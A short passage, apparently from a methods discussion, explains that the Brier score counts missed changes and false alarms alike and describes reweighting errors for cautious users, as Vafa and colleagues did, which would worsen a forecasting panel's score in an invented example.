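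The Brier score also weights missed changes and false alarms equally, though a developer may care far more about missed changes. Vafa and colleagues handled this by giving wrong answers more weight for cautious users, and the same adjustment would work here. It would make the panel's score much worse in the invented example, because nearly all of the panel's error comes from changes it did not expect.
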